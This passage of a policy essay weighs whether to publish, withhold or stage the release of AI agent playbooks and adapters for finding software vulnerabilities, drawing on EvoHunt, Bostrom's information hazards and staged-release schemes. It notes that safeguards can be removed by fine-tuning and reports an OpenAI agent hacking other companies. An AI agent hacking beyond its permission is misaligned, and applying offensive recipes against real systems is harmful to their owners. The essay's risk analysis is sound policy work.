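Critics can also point out that these releases are good advertising. SpecterOps' *Know the adversary Stop the adversary* claims that over 95% of red teams rely on the firm's open-source work. McGuire tells prospective customers to judge the company by its public projects, and Outflank ends its announcement by inviting readers to see its commercial tools. When SpecterOps rebuilt the free edition of BloodHound, its vice president of products, Justin Kohler, told Dark Reading that the release was a thank-you to users and would also speed up work on the paid edition.

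The argument can be right even if a firm has a commercial motive for making it, since a tool can help both its publisher and other defenders. Firms can also profit from secrecy, and McGuire complains that many do. But the motive is a reason to be cautious about a firm's own account of the benefits, and it may also influence what the firm publishes. A company gains attention from an impressive release and suffers little if a criminal uses it against someone else.

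### Recipes that people can read

People can read a text recipe in a way that they cannot read weights. Wang and colleagues describe EvoHunt's playbooks as procedures that people can inspect, improve and keep in successive versions. A reader can find and correct a mistaken step or a hidden command. By contrast, reading the 13 numbers that improved a model's mathematics would not show what they do.

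Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, writes that most developers install plug-ins for Anthropic's coding agent without reading the source code, and that nobody vets the plug-ins centrally. Publishing the source code still helps, because one careful reader can warn everyone else. Trail of Bits also maintains a separate collection of other authors' skills that it has checked.

A more basic objection is that a reader cannot tell from a dual-use recipe how people will use it, because an attacker and a maintainer would follow the same steps. The reader also cannot easily tell how much the recipe will help, because someone has to run a model with and without it.

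McGuire argues that publishing an attack technique helps the industry detect it. This makes sense for many of the SpecterOps and Outflank skills because they concern intrusions into a victim's network, where activity leaves traces. It makes less sense for a playbook for finding flaws in source code. In the threat model that Wang and colleagues use, the attacker studies a copy of the software on a private machine, so the defender has nothing to detect at that stage. Defenders would mainly use such a playbook to find the flaws in the same code and fix them first.

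### Results that others can rerun

Trail of Bits' *Deeply Committed to Open Source* makes the scientific argument: "Advancing the science of security means sharing the work." EvoHunt illustrates why sharing matters. GLM-5.1 with EvoHunt's playbook matched 11.3% of the test advisories and produced 31 full exploits, while Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial scanning product, matched 9.2% and produced 13. But Codex Security uses a different model and different software, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the playbook.

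A better test would run EvoHunt's playbook and one written by human experts in the same agent. Ziyue Wang, the paper's first author, said in Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* that this is difficult because many of the best expert workflows are proprietary. The team also wanted a comparison with Anthropic's Mythos model but could not get access.

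Wang and colleagues released their benchmark materials and scoring records so others could check the work. If the playbooks were also public, another team could run the two Qwen models without their adapters and measure the missing direct gain.

This argument supports sharing recipes with independent researchers, but not necessarily with everyone, because a second laboratory can repeat an experiment using a recipe it received privately. Open publication still has an advantage, since the original authors cannot choose who checks their results.

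### Small defenders and concentrated ability

A good recipe costs money to develop but almost nothing to copy. Help Net Security points out that one organisation can pay to develop a playbook and then run it on inexpensive models indefinitely. A small Qwen model with an EvoHunt playbook cost about a third as much per case as the larger system. If the organisation publishes the playbook, a volunteer maintaining a small project can make the same saving without paying for its development.

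A private recipe mainly benefits its owner and the owner's clients. Guido reports that on suitable projects, Trail of Bits auditors went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200 by running groups of specialised agents, whose skills draw on 14 years of audits. Few small organisations could build that from nothing. Large companies sometimes publish their methods. The bank Capital One released VulnHunter, which turns a code-review procedure into a set of agents, one of which checks proposed fixes. In a review of the project, PentesterLab (2026) suggested that a strong method may give more of an advantage in this kind of work than a better model. If so, keeping methods secret would concentrate ability even when everyone can use the same models.

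The US government listed similar benefits when it considered open-weight models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) came from an agency of the Commerce Department, which had received 332 public comments. It identified three main benefits of open weights:

- More people and organisations, including those with few resources, can take part in AI research and development.
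- A few large developers have less control over the market.
- Users can run a model without sending their data to another company.

The report predates the Agent Skills format and concerns weights rather than text, but the first two benefits apply to recipes in much the same way. The third requires both a recipe and an open-weight model. Guido wanted to run models locally to keep clients' code confidential, but wrote in March 2026 that open models were not yet good enough. A recipe that improves an open model at auditing would make running it locally more practical.

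NTIA found that the evidence in 2024 did not justify restrictions on openness, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended monitoring the risks.

A free recipe also leaves a small defender with much of the work. At Trail of Bits, an auditor validates every bug that AI finds before it goes into a client's report. A volunteer who runs the same kind of agent has to separate real flaws from false alarms and then fix them. EvoHunt did some of this work for open-source projects by reporting flaws to them, and maintainers had confirmed 28 of these flaws across 18 projects when the paper appeared. That helped defenders, but it came from EvoHunt's own use of the playbooks and did not depend on publishing them.

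### Attackers who can make their own

The case for openness also relies on the claim that secrecy would not stop serious attackers. Frank argues that the weaknesses already exist in excessive permissions, old systems and faulty settings, and that attackers with AI will find them whatever defenders do. A recipe's author may be only slightly ahead of others, and the subscriptions for EvoHunt's playbooks cost just $1,400.

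This argument can also undercut the case for publication, because if anyone can make a recipe, defenders can too, and publishing it gives them little. Publication matters only to people who would not otherwise have an equally good recipe, including volunteer maintainers and small companies, but also attackers with little skill or patience. The claim about capable attackers does not cover this last group, so supporters of publication also have to show that the gain to defenders outweighs the gain to attackers.

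The same reasoning would permit publishing a working exploit before anyone has fixed the flaw, since a capable attacker might have found the flaw anyway. SpecterOps rejects that conclusion, as its exception for new vulnerabilities shows. The firm could defend the distinction by arguing that a particular flaw has an owner who can fix it, so delaying publication has a clear purpose and an end. A general method for finding flaws has no single owner, and there is no date on which it becomes harmless.

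SpecterOps favours some control over the models themselves. Six days before the firm released its skills, Frank wrote that wider access to advanced AI requires authorisation, safeguards and accountable use. Publishing the recipe while controlling the strongest models is consistent, but it protects people only if those controls work and the recipe adds little to what downloadable models can already do.

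The claim about capable attackers is most convincing for recipes that restate widely used methods. It is weaker for a recipe much better than anything in circulation, because even a skilled attacker would need time to match it, and defenders could use that time to find and fix flaws.

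## The case for withholding some recipes

People who favour withholding object only to publishing recipes that would greatly increase an attacker's chance of doing serious harm. They argue that authors cannot take back a published recipe, that it may help unskilled attackers most, that other people bear any harm it causes, and that it may become more dangerous as models improve.

### A published recipe stays public

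Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that releasing a model has no "undo" function. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make the same point about open-weight models in *Beyond the Binary*. This applies at least as well to text recipes, which anyone can copy in a moment. An author can delete the original from GitHub but not the copies on other people's computers.

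Someone who publishes a recipe also cannot make people accept a correction. Seger and colleagues note that malicious users have a reason to avoid safer versions. Princeton Engineering (2024) gives an example from image generation. When people used a closed Microsoft model to make nude images of Taylor Swift, the company could fix the problem quickly. Nobody can do the same for the offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open model, because users have the model itself and can remove its safeguards.

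An author who keeps a recipe private can still publish it later. This is a reason to wait even if publication would probably do more good than harm, provided the author expects to learn something or defences to improve in the meantime. But waiting can also do permanent harm, since nobody can undo a break-in that a public recipe would have prevented.

### Attackers with little skill

A recipe that saves an expert time may also let a novice attempt something they previously couldn't. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about fine-tuning in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They imagine many small groups that want to carry out an attack, each weighing the gain against the resources required. Easier fine-tuning reduces the resources required without changing the gain, so some groups that would have given up go ahead.

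The same methods could help governments find and stop attackers, which would make attacks harder. Chan and colleagues think the methods still make attacks easier overall, but they describe substantial uncertainty about the balance between attack and defence, especially in cybersecurity. The argument applies well to text recipes because their users do not have to train anything. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites studies of biological weapons with conflicting findings on whether novices benefit much in practice.

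### Who bears the harm

If a criminal uses a recipe in an attack, the victims bear most of the loss. The recipe's author can expect few consequences, partly because someone else chose the model and the target. Liability is unsettled even for companies that develop models. After an OpenAI agent hacked other companies, Porcaro (2026) wrote in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the debate had not resolved who should pay.

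Strangers also receive most of the benefit. A volunteer who uses a free recipe to fix a program pays the recipe's author nothing. Authors may therefore give too little weight to both the harms and the benefits of a recipe, and it is not obvious which mistake is larger. The incentives still favour publishing, because a release attracts attention and a decision to withhold usually goes unnoticed.

### The same recipe with a better model

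An author can test a recipe only on the models that exist at the time, but a text recipe will also work with later ones. Seger and colleagues describe a similar problem with open models, which users can fine-tune or connect to other systems, changing their behaviour in ways that nobody can test before release. A recipe that seems harmless because current models cannot follow it might become useful to attackers a year later, when newer models can.

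EvoHunt's results show why a better model does not necessarily make a recipe more valuable. When both models used the GLM playbook, GLM-5.1 found more vulnerabilities than the 27B student, but it gained less from the playbook because it had already found most of that number without it. An attacker with a future model may be able to do more with the recipe than an attacker today, with the recipe contributing a smaller share of that success.

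Lan and colleagues, by contrast, found skills that helped a strong model more than a weak one. The risk from a text recipe could therefore rise or fall as models improve. This concern applies less to a LoRA adapter because it does not fit a new base model.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a name to the general problem of harmful knowledge. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types in the paper are relevant to recipes:

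- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Simply showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something especially potent, even if it is already public.

Publishing an attack playbook creates a data hazard. Announcing that AI agents wrote an effective one for $1,400 creates an idea hazard, even if the playbook stays private. A curated library of well-known attack methods can create an attention hazard, because it shows attackers which of the many possible methods experts consider worth using. A recipe can therefore be risky even if everything in it is already public.

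Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, announcing that a recipe is too dangerous to release may encourage others to develop one.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups may develop similar recipes, and any one of them can make the method public, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even if every group is trying to do what is best for everyone. The paper compares the problem to an auction. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

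Suppose that publishing a recipe would in fact do more harm than good. If N groups hold it and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten groups each independently have a 10% chance of publishing a recipe, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty groups, it is about 88%.

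The formula assumes that the groups err independently. If all ten relied on the same risk assessment and always reached the same verdict, the chance of publication would be only 10%. If they followed a shared verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 38%. Real groups read the same research and consult some of the same experts, so 65% is probably too high for ten groups with this error rate. The chance could exceed 65% only if the groups tended to make their mistakes on different recipes.

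In this example, one group can also achieve little alone. If one of the ten decides never to publish, the chance that another group publishes is still 61%. The argument therefore supports a shared rule much more strongly than it supports restraint by a single author, although such restraint might still delay publication.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, hold a vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value of an action is above zero. If four people can each act alone, each should act only when their estimate is at least as large as a typical error.

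Scientists have sometimes coordinated in this way. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because of safety concerns. The pause lasted until the following February, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar. Recipe authors would find this harder, since they may not know who else has developed a similar one, and discussing their work could reveal the method they want to protect.

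*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post responding to the paper, argues that unilateral action usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same objection with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a fair vote might include the wider public. They also accept that caution can go too far if a group is already biased against acting alone.

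The same mathematics applies when any one person can block a release, so giving many people a veto would suppress useful recipes as reliably as having no checks releases harmful ones. If a harmless recipe needed approval from ten independent reviewers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, it would have a 65% chance of staying private.

### Many people sharing the cost of an adaptation

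Chan and colleagues also described how people who mean no harm could contribute to a harmful model. If one person fine-tunes a model for a language and another fine-tunes the same base model for a task, a third can combine the results to perform the task in that language. Someone with a harmful purpose could similarly collect parts that others had published for ordinary reasons and pay only for the missing ones.

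Combining separately published parts would also make oversight harder. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time and money, the contributors may be anonymous, and testing each part alone could miss what the parts can do together. In 2023, Chan and colleagues called combining expert-level models highly speculative, and thought that models of the time would not help much with their main example, a chemical attack. In Ge's 2026 experiment, a model switched between two adapters during a job, but the tasks were artificial data-processing ones.

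Chan and colleagues noted that cheap fine-tuning helps independent researchers and speakers of minority languages. They recommended work on models that resist harmful changes, and did not propose to stop people from fine-tuning models.

### When Seger and colleagues would withhold a model

Seger and colleagues accepted that open-source release had mostly been beneficial up to 2023, but argued that some future models might pose such extreme risks that developers should not open-source them, "at least not initially". By extreme risks they meant significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society.

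One recommendation is that developers consider both how a model could be misused and whether they could provide the benefits of openness another way. The second consideration is important for recipes because private sharing may be enough for scientists who want to check a result, but there may be no substitute for publication if the benefit depends on thousands of unknown volunteers.

Few recipes would meet Seger and colleagues' standard of extreme risk, since a skill that finds ordinary bugs does not threaten society's key functions. But they also called for detailed standards on when to release a model's components, based on the risks of different combinations. The same approach would suit recipes, because a recipe could be harmless with one model and dangerous with another.

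### Developers, distributors and the first major attack

Later work has looked beyond the developer's decision to release a model. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* through the Belfer Center. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

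In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper says the study counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. Either model would help them, and a public recipe could give it a procedure to follow. On this view, withholding recipes matters most when model safeguards have failed.

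But if safeguards are weak, attackers may get enough help without a recipe. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer study, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, who said the group had been using AI for years. These reports show demand for AI assistance, but a recipe would add to the danger only if it provided something the chatbots did not.

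*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with terrorists mostly using commercial models and widely available tools instead of developing their own. That pattern makes a sudden catastrophe seem less likely, but it also means that terrorists would depend on what other people make available.

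People can be concerned about distribution without opposing open models. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) found that many of the models it tested meaningfully helped with bomb-making or planning a mass-casualty attack when asked simple questions. It still does not want a ban on open models, and favours action where people evaluate and distribute them. For recipes, that would mean checking particular files, a much narrower policy than discouraging publication in general.

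### Would the argument forbid textbooks?

A chemistry textbook contains true information that could help a poisoner, so it fits Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. Meeting the definition is therefore not enough to justify withholding something, and Bostrom does not use it that way. His paper lists ways information can cause harm and explicitly leaves open how those harms compare with the benefits.

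Supporters of withholding can point to two differences between recipes and textbooks. First, suppressing a textbook would achieve little because most of its contents are available in other books. The same is true of recipes that repeat common advice, but not of those that contain something new. Second, readers have to learn from a textbook before they can use it, whereas an agent can carry out a recipe for someone who has learned nothing.

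The difference in learning is becoming less clear, because an agent can read a textbook too. So far, a recipe seems to help an agent more than a textbook does, since compact skills did much better than comprehensive documentation in *SkillsBench*. If future models can turn a textbook into a working procedure, withholding the procedure will achieve less.

### The cost to defenders

Withholding a recipe also keeps it from people who would use it to protect themselves. The owner can reduce this harm by running the recipe for them and reporting the results privately, as the EvoHunt team did. But someone has to pay for each scan, and software needs new scans as it changes. An outsider also cannot scan a company's private code without access to it. For well-known open-source projects, private reporting is therefore a better substitute for the recipe than it is for most businesses.

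People who agree about the risks can still disagree about the right choice. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the costs and benefits of releasing models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The essay says its verdict depends substantially on a greater worry about AI systems escaping human control. Someone worried mainly about terrorism could weigh the same costs and benefits differently.

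### Recognising a dangerous recipe in advance

A recipe's author may not be able to predict how people will misuse it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts have not thought of many of the risks from advanced AI, partly because they tend to infer future dangers from past experience. The paper proposes a systematic process for imagining catastrophes and refining the scenarios. This could work for a large laboratory but would be a lot to ask of a volunteer posting a skill.

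A recipe with unknown risks may be unsafe to publish, but a rule to withhold every such recipe would prevent almost all publication. The Belfer study's thresholds don't settle which recipes to withhold, because they measure the damage from an attack rather than the danger of publishing a recipe. An author can get more useful evidence by running a current model on realistic tasks with and without the recipe. A small difference would be weak evidence about next year's models, but a large increase in working exploits would be a good reason to delay publication.

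## The case for releasing recipes in stages

An author with reason to delay a recipe still has to decide which parts to hold back, from whom and for how long. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) describes openness as a continuum and lists several positions along it: an author can remove problematic details, release components gradually while watching for misuse, give access only to trusted people who accept terms of use, or publish a less capable version.

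Supporters of this middle position point out that people need different things from a release. A scientist checking a result needs the test cases and scores, and a volunteer maintainer needs to know about the flaws in one project, but neither necessarily needs the whole procedure.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

The best-known early example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk, so it released a small version first, then larger ones, and finally the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

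Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could keep it, so the stages only postponed full release. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which people use a system through its developer's service and never receive a copy. Today's hosted models work this way.

According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that whether publishing research helps attackers depends on the field. They warned against applying software security's disclosure rules wholesale to AI. Those rules delay publication until the vendor has had time to release a patch, so they suit the flaws that an audit playbook finds but not the playbook itself.

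### Staged release of whole models

Özcan and colleagues would make a model's openness depend on evidence that it is safe. Most models could stay open. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, under arrangements like UK Biobank's for medical data. Other people could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the raw weights. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements need continuing investment and monitoring.

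The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* includes staged deployment in its toolkit, along with know-your-customer checks, which identify a system's users. But the institute considers two other measures among the most important: filtering harmful material out of the training data, and full-access audits, in which testers can modify the model as an attacker would. Such audits are necessary because users can undo current protective training in minutes.

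*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines tested two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before releasing their weights. The company ran its own tests for dangerous abilities and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions performed about as well as other open-weight models, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

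That standard compares a model with what is already public. A model slightly stronger than its predecessors could pass, and so could the next one, even if the total increase over several releases was large. Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models approach the frontier, and proposes stages for stronger models:

- Defenders get early access through a hosted service, so they can find weaknesses and patch systems.
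- Vetted defenders get to fine-tune the model and build tools that detect or block attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internals.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to misuse the model.

Open weights follow only if the evidence supports releasing them. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. It also says that defenders prepare by working with a capable model, but that every expansion of access adds people who could misuse it.

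### Why these schemes fit recipes badly

A recipe's capability depends on the model that uses it. EvoHunt's GPT playbook helped GPT-5.4 far more than it helped the small A3B student. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes scoring each version of an offensive model on standard tests and assigning it to a release tier. A recipe's score would apply only to the model it was tested with, so a new model could put the same file in a different tier.

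*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) asks people who build hacking tools to test them with at least two models, which helps separate the tool's contribution from the model's. This is a sensible minimum for recipes too, although the result would depend on which models the author chose.

Recipes also cost so little to make that their authors often cannot treat safety testing as a small addition to the budget, as a large developer can when training a model. EvoHunt's GLM playbook required four subscriptions at about $144 each, or $576 in total. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 27B student cost $0.80 per case, so running it on all 371 test cases with and without a playbook would cost about $594. Testing the GLM playbook on this one small model would therefore cost about as much as writing it, not including the cost of checking the findings.

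Many authors also lack a safety team. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* says academics work on low budgets and have strong incentives to publish, while others build the results into their own tools. Three of EvoHunt's six authors handled both the manual checking and the reports to maintainers. Righetti and Boulanin describe a similar problem in robotics, where researchers have no incentive to assess risks before uploading software to GitHub.

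*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* sets a lighter standard for tools than for models. It recommends that developers of models with offensive abilities keep the weights closed and check users' identities. For tools, it recommends that authors publish a safety review covering what the tool will refuse to do and how others might modify it. A small team could produce such a review, but it would not restrict who uses the tool.

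The UK AI Security Institute's preferred protections are also hard to apply to text. Anyone who has a playbook can read and change all of it, and it has no training data to filter. Thinking Machines hopes that developers can filter specialised biological knowledge, such as laboratory protocols, out of a model's training data, but a recipe containing those protocols could supply them to an agent that loaded it.

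Text does have one advantage over model weights for staged release. An author can easily leave a chapter out of a playbook, but removing a dangerous ability from a model's weights is a research problem.

### What researchers hold back now

Security researchers already release some parts of their work and withhold others. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, and it uncovered 23 that nobody had reported. The researchers released the harness, 13 app environments and 495 automated probes, but withheld the agents' exploits and run logs. They included five of the new vulnerabilities, which were public by then, and plan to add the others as fixes become available.

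*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) similarly makes anonymised results public, but not exploit instructions, raw logs or patches. Even a patch can show an attacker where the flaw was. *RangeFactory* (2026), a system that builds practice networks for security tests, requires a security review before exploits, logs or written guides are released.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) had a more restrictive release. The team consulted several university offices and informed Canadian government bodies before publishing. Only the team can see the source code and agent configurations, although the university is setting up a process for qualified researchers to request access. The team planned to publish the test environment.

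By contrast, *COHORT* (2026), which uses simulated attacks to improve the defences of computer networks, released the prompts for every agent, the attack profiles and the conversation logs. The agents' code is private, though requests for it will be considered. So the parts a stranger could most easily reuse with another harness are public.

EvoHunt's approach is less clear. Wang and colleagues advise reviewing playbooks, logs and reproduction scripts before release, to avoid publishing exploit details beyond those in existing advisories. They describe their public repository as containing "paper artifacts, benchmark materials, and scoring records", but "paper artifacts" may or may not include the playbooks.

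The proposed review would also miss the main concern about a playbook, which is that it could make an attacker's agent much better at finding new flaws. EvoHunt's revision agent had instructions to write only general guidance, so a playbook that poses this risk could pass without any cuts.

Some plans for staged release are conditional. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (*MiST*, 2026) trained two models for cybersecurity and raised their average scores on security tests by 13.1 and 8.6 percentage points. They say they will test for misuse before deciding what to release, and that higher-risk items "may be" released in stages or under access controls "when warranted". They do not define when these measures would be warranted, so they have stated an intention without committing to any particular form of release.

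### Checklists and conference rules

Authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, fill in a checklist that includes a question about their safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026), *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liao and Yu, 2026) and *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) all answer "not applicable".

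These are only three examples, and the answers are defensible because none of the papers released a trained model. But the question's examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so someone releasing a playbook could reasonably conclude that it does not apply. The question also covers only what a paper releases, so Xu and colleagues did not have to consider who might use their improved method for merging adapters.

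Ge did publish two adapters, arguing that they pose "no incremental risk" because the invented notations have no real-world use. That is a good reason for releasing those two, but it would not apply to an adapter trained to write exploits. *LoRAWeaver* (2026), a paper on choosing adapters from a library, recommends that such libraries document each adapter's training data, intended use and limitations, and restrict access where appropriate.

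Security conferences can push authors to publish their research materials. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share datasets, scripts and code "publicly and permanently", and the conference can reject an accepted paper if they do not. Its 2026 call for artefacts allows exceptions for ethical concerns, giving unpatched exploits as an example, but still expects authors to share everything else. An author could argue that a powerful playbook deserves an exception, but could not withdraw a permanently shared file that later proved dangerous.

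### Dividing up an audit playbook

Suppose a small team has written a playbook as effective as EvoHunt's. It could divide the release as follows:

| Release | Parts | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Test cases from public advisories, scores and the standard of evidence for a finding | Others can check the scoring and test their own playbooks | Attackers learn that the approach works and how to discard false alarms |
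| After patches exist | Details of newly found flaws and scripts that reproduce them | Maintainers can fix the flaws before attackers read about them | Users do not know they are exposed, and researchers have to wait |
| To vetted users | The full playbook and its execution adapters | Other laboratories can measure the uplift, and defenders can start scanning | The team has to vet people, others go without, and copies may leak |
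| Never | Exploits for software that nobody will patch, and logs from private code | Attackers do not get a ready-made attack | Outsiders cannot check those results |

EvoHunt shows why publishing the logs requires care. Most of the 27B student's unmatched findings were probably real, so the logs could reveal unfixed flaws. Even among the 28 vulnerabilities that maintainers had confirmed, Wang and colleagues listed three as still being fixed and six as accepted, with no fix recorded.

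The team could also publish only the playbook's security knowledge, much of which may already be in textbooks, and restrict the workflow. Wang and colleagues divide a playbook into workflow, security knowledge and validation rules. In the GLM playbook, 1,892 of the 2,177 lines are knowledge and 284 are workflow. But nobody has measured how well either part works alone. Nearly every accepted revision changed both, so the parts may depend on each other, or one may provide most of the benefit. The team would have to test each part before assuming it was safe.

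Before publishing the full playbook, the team could run it on widely used projects and report what it found. At $0.80 per run, scanning 10,000 projects with the 27B student would cost about $8,000. At the rate in EvoHunt's test, the scan would produce about 5,900 serious-looking findings, perhaps a quarter of them false alarms. The rate might be lower in these projects, because every test case had a known flaw. People would still have to check thousands of reports, and their time would limit how much the delay achieved. The team should therefore start with the projects that the most other software depends on.

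*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* suggests another way to help maintainers, which is to turn an offensive agent's findings into proposed patches and tests that detect the flaw if it returns. Maintainers could use these immediately without receiving the attack procedure.

EvoHunt's figures support delaying the release of a playbook like this by some months, with vetted access in the meantime. The GLM playbook and its adapter nearly doubled the number of full exploits the 27B student achieved, a large enough gain to justify giving defenders a head start. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify, because other teams could write similar playbooks cheaply.

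### Who gets access

Critics object that vetting favours insiders. A university laboratory or a large security firm can easily prove that it is legitimate, but a volunteer maintainer may have no credentials. Özcan and colleagues raise a version of this problem themselves. They ask whether some future models would be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They think withholding such models might still be the safest policy.

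For an audit playbook, the team could ask for evidence that is easier for outsiders to provide. A maintainer could prove control of a project by making a small change to it, and the team could then scan the project and send back the results. The team would not have to judge the maintainer's character, but control of a project does not guarantee good intentions. The person who put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a program distributed with Linux, had become one of its maintainers. Even so, someone like that would learn about flaws in only one project and would not get a tool for attacking others.

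A company that would not show the team its private code would need its own copy of the playbook, so the team would again have to vet applicants. Hugging Face can hold a download until the author approves it, but the author still has to decide whom to trust.

### If a copy leaks

The other common objection is that delay achieves nothing if a vetted user leaks the file. A usage agreement offers limited protection. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

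The risk of a leak grows with the number of users. If each user independently has a 1% chance of leaking the playbook in any month, the chance of at least one leak over three months is about 14% with five users and 78% with fifty. Admitting more outsiders would make the scheme fairer but a leak more likely, so the team cannot fully answer both objections.

Even if a recipe leaks, the delay before the leak still helps, because flaws that maintainers fixed in that time stay fixed. The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads of a released model can slow its spread, though this would help less with a playbook, which is easier to pass on. A private leak could be worse than a public one, because attackers would have the playbook while the team still believed that only defenders did.

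The team could reduce this risk through structured access, by running the playbook for approved users. It would return only the final report, because users who could talk to the agent directly might persuade it to repeat the playbook. The team would have to pay for the service and maintain it, which is practical for a few months but much harder to do indefinitely on an academic budget.

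## Whether publication gives users something they could not get anyway

Restricting a recipe protects people only if attackers cannot easily get the same help elsewhere, and publishing it helps defenders only if they do not already have something as good. Both sides of the dispute therefore need to know what the recipe adds to what users could already find or make.

For a particular user, task and deadline, a recipe's marginal uplift U is:

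U = P(success with the recipe and everything else) − P(success with everything else)

A recipe's uplift is the amount it raises a user's probability of success above what they could achieve with everything else available to them, including the best model they can get, other people's recipes and any recipe they could write in time. If a novice would produce a working exploit 20% of the time without the recipe and 35% of the time with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. An expert who would succeed 80% of the time anyway can gain at most 20 points.

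The best measurements so far compare recipes with no recipe, but real users can already get free ones, such as GitHub's taskflows or the Trail of Bits skills. Wang and colleagues compared EvoHunt's playbooks with an empty playbook, and Li and colleagues compared curated skills with no skills. Neither team tested against the free alternatives, so their results may overstate what publication adds. For example, EvoHunt's playbook and adapter raised the 27B student from 9 matches to 24, an uplift of 15. If one of the free recipes would have raised it to 15 matches, the marginal uplift would be 9.

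Publication can also change how many people attempt an attack. If 10,000 people were going to try anyway, raising their success rate by one percentage point would produce 100 more successes. If an easy recipe also attracted another 1,000 people, and 20% of them succeeded, that would add 200 more.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a general version of this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst using their framework first assesses how serious a specific threat already is and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what an open model adds to the threat and considers how hard that would be to defend against. Showing that a model gives harmful instructions does not establish added risk if a search engine provides the same ones.

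The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same idea in its voluntary guidelines for AI developers. The second public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers only the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces. NIST closed the consultation in March 2025 and then began processing the comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

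NIST gives several reasons to be cautious about test results. An attack usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Attackers may already have tools that suit them better. A cheap test can also suggest a danger that a more realistic test does not confirm.

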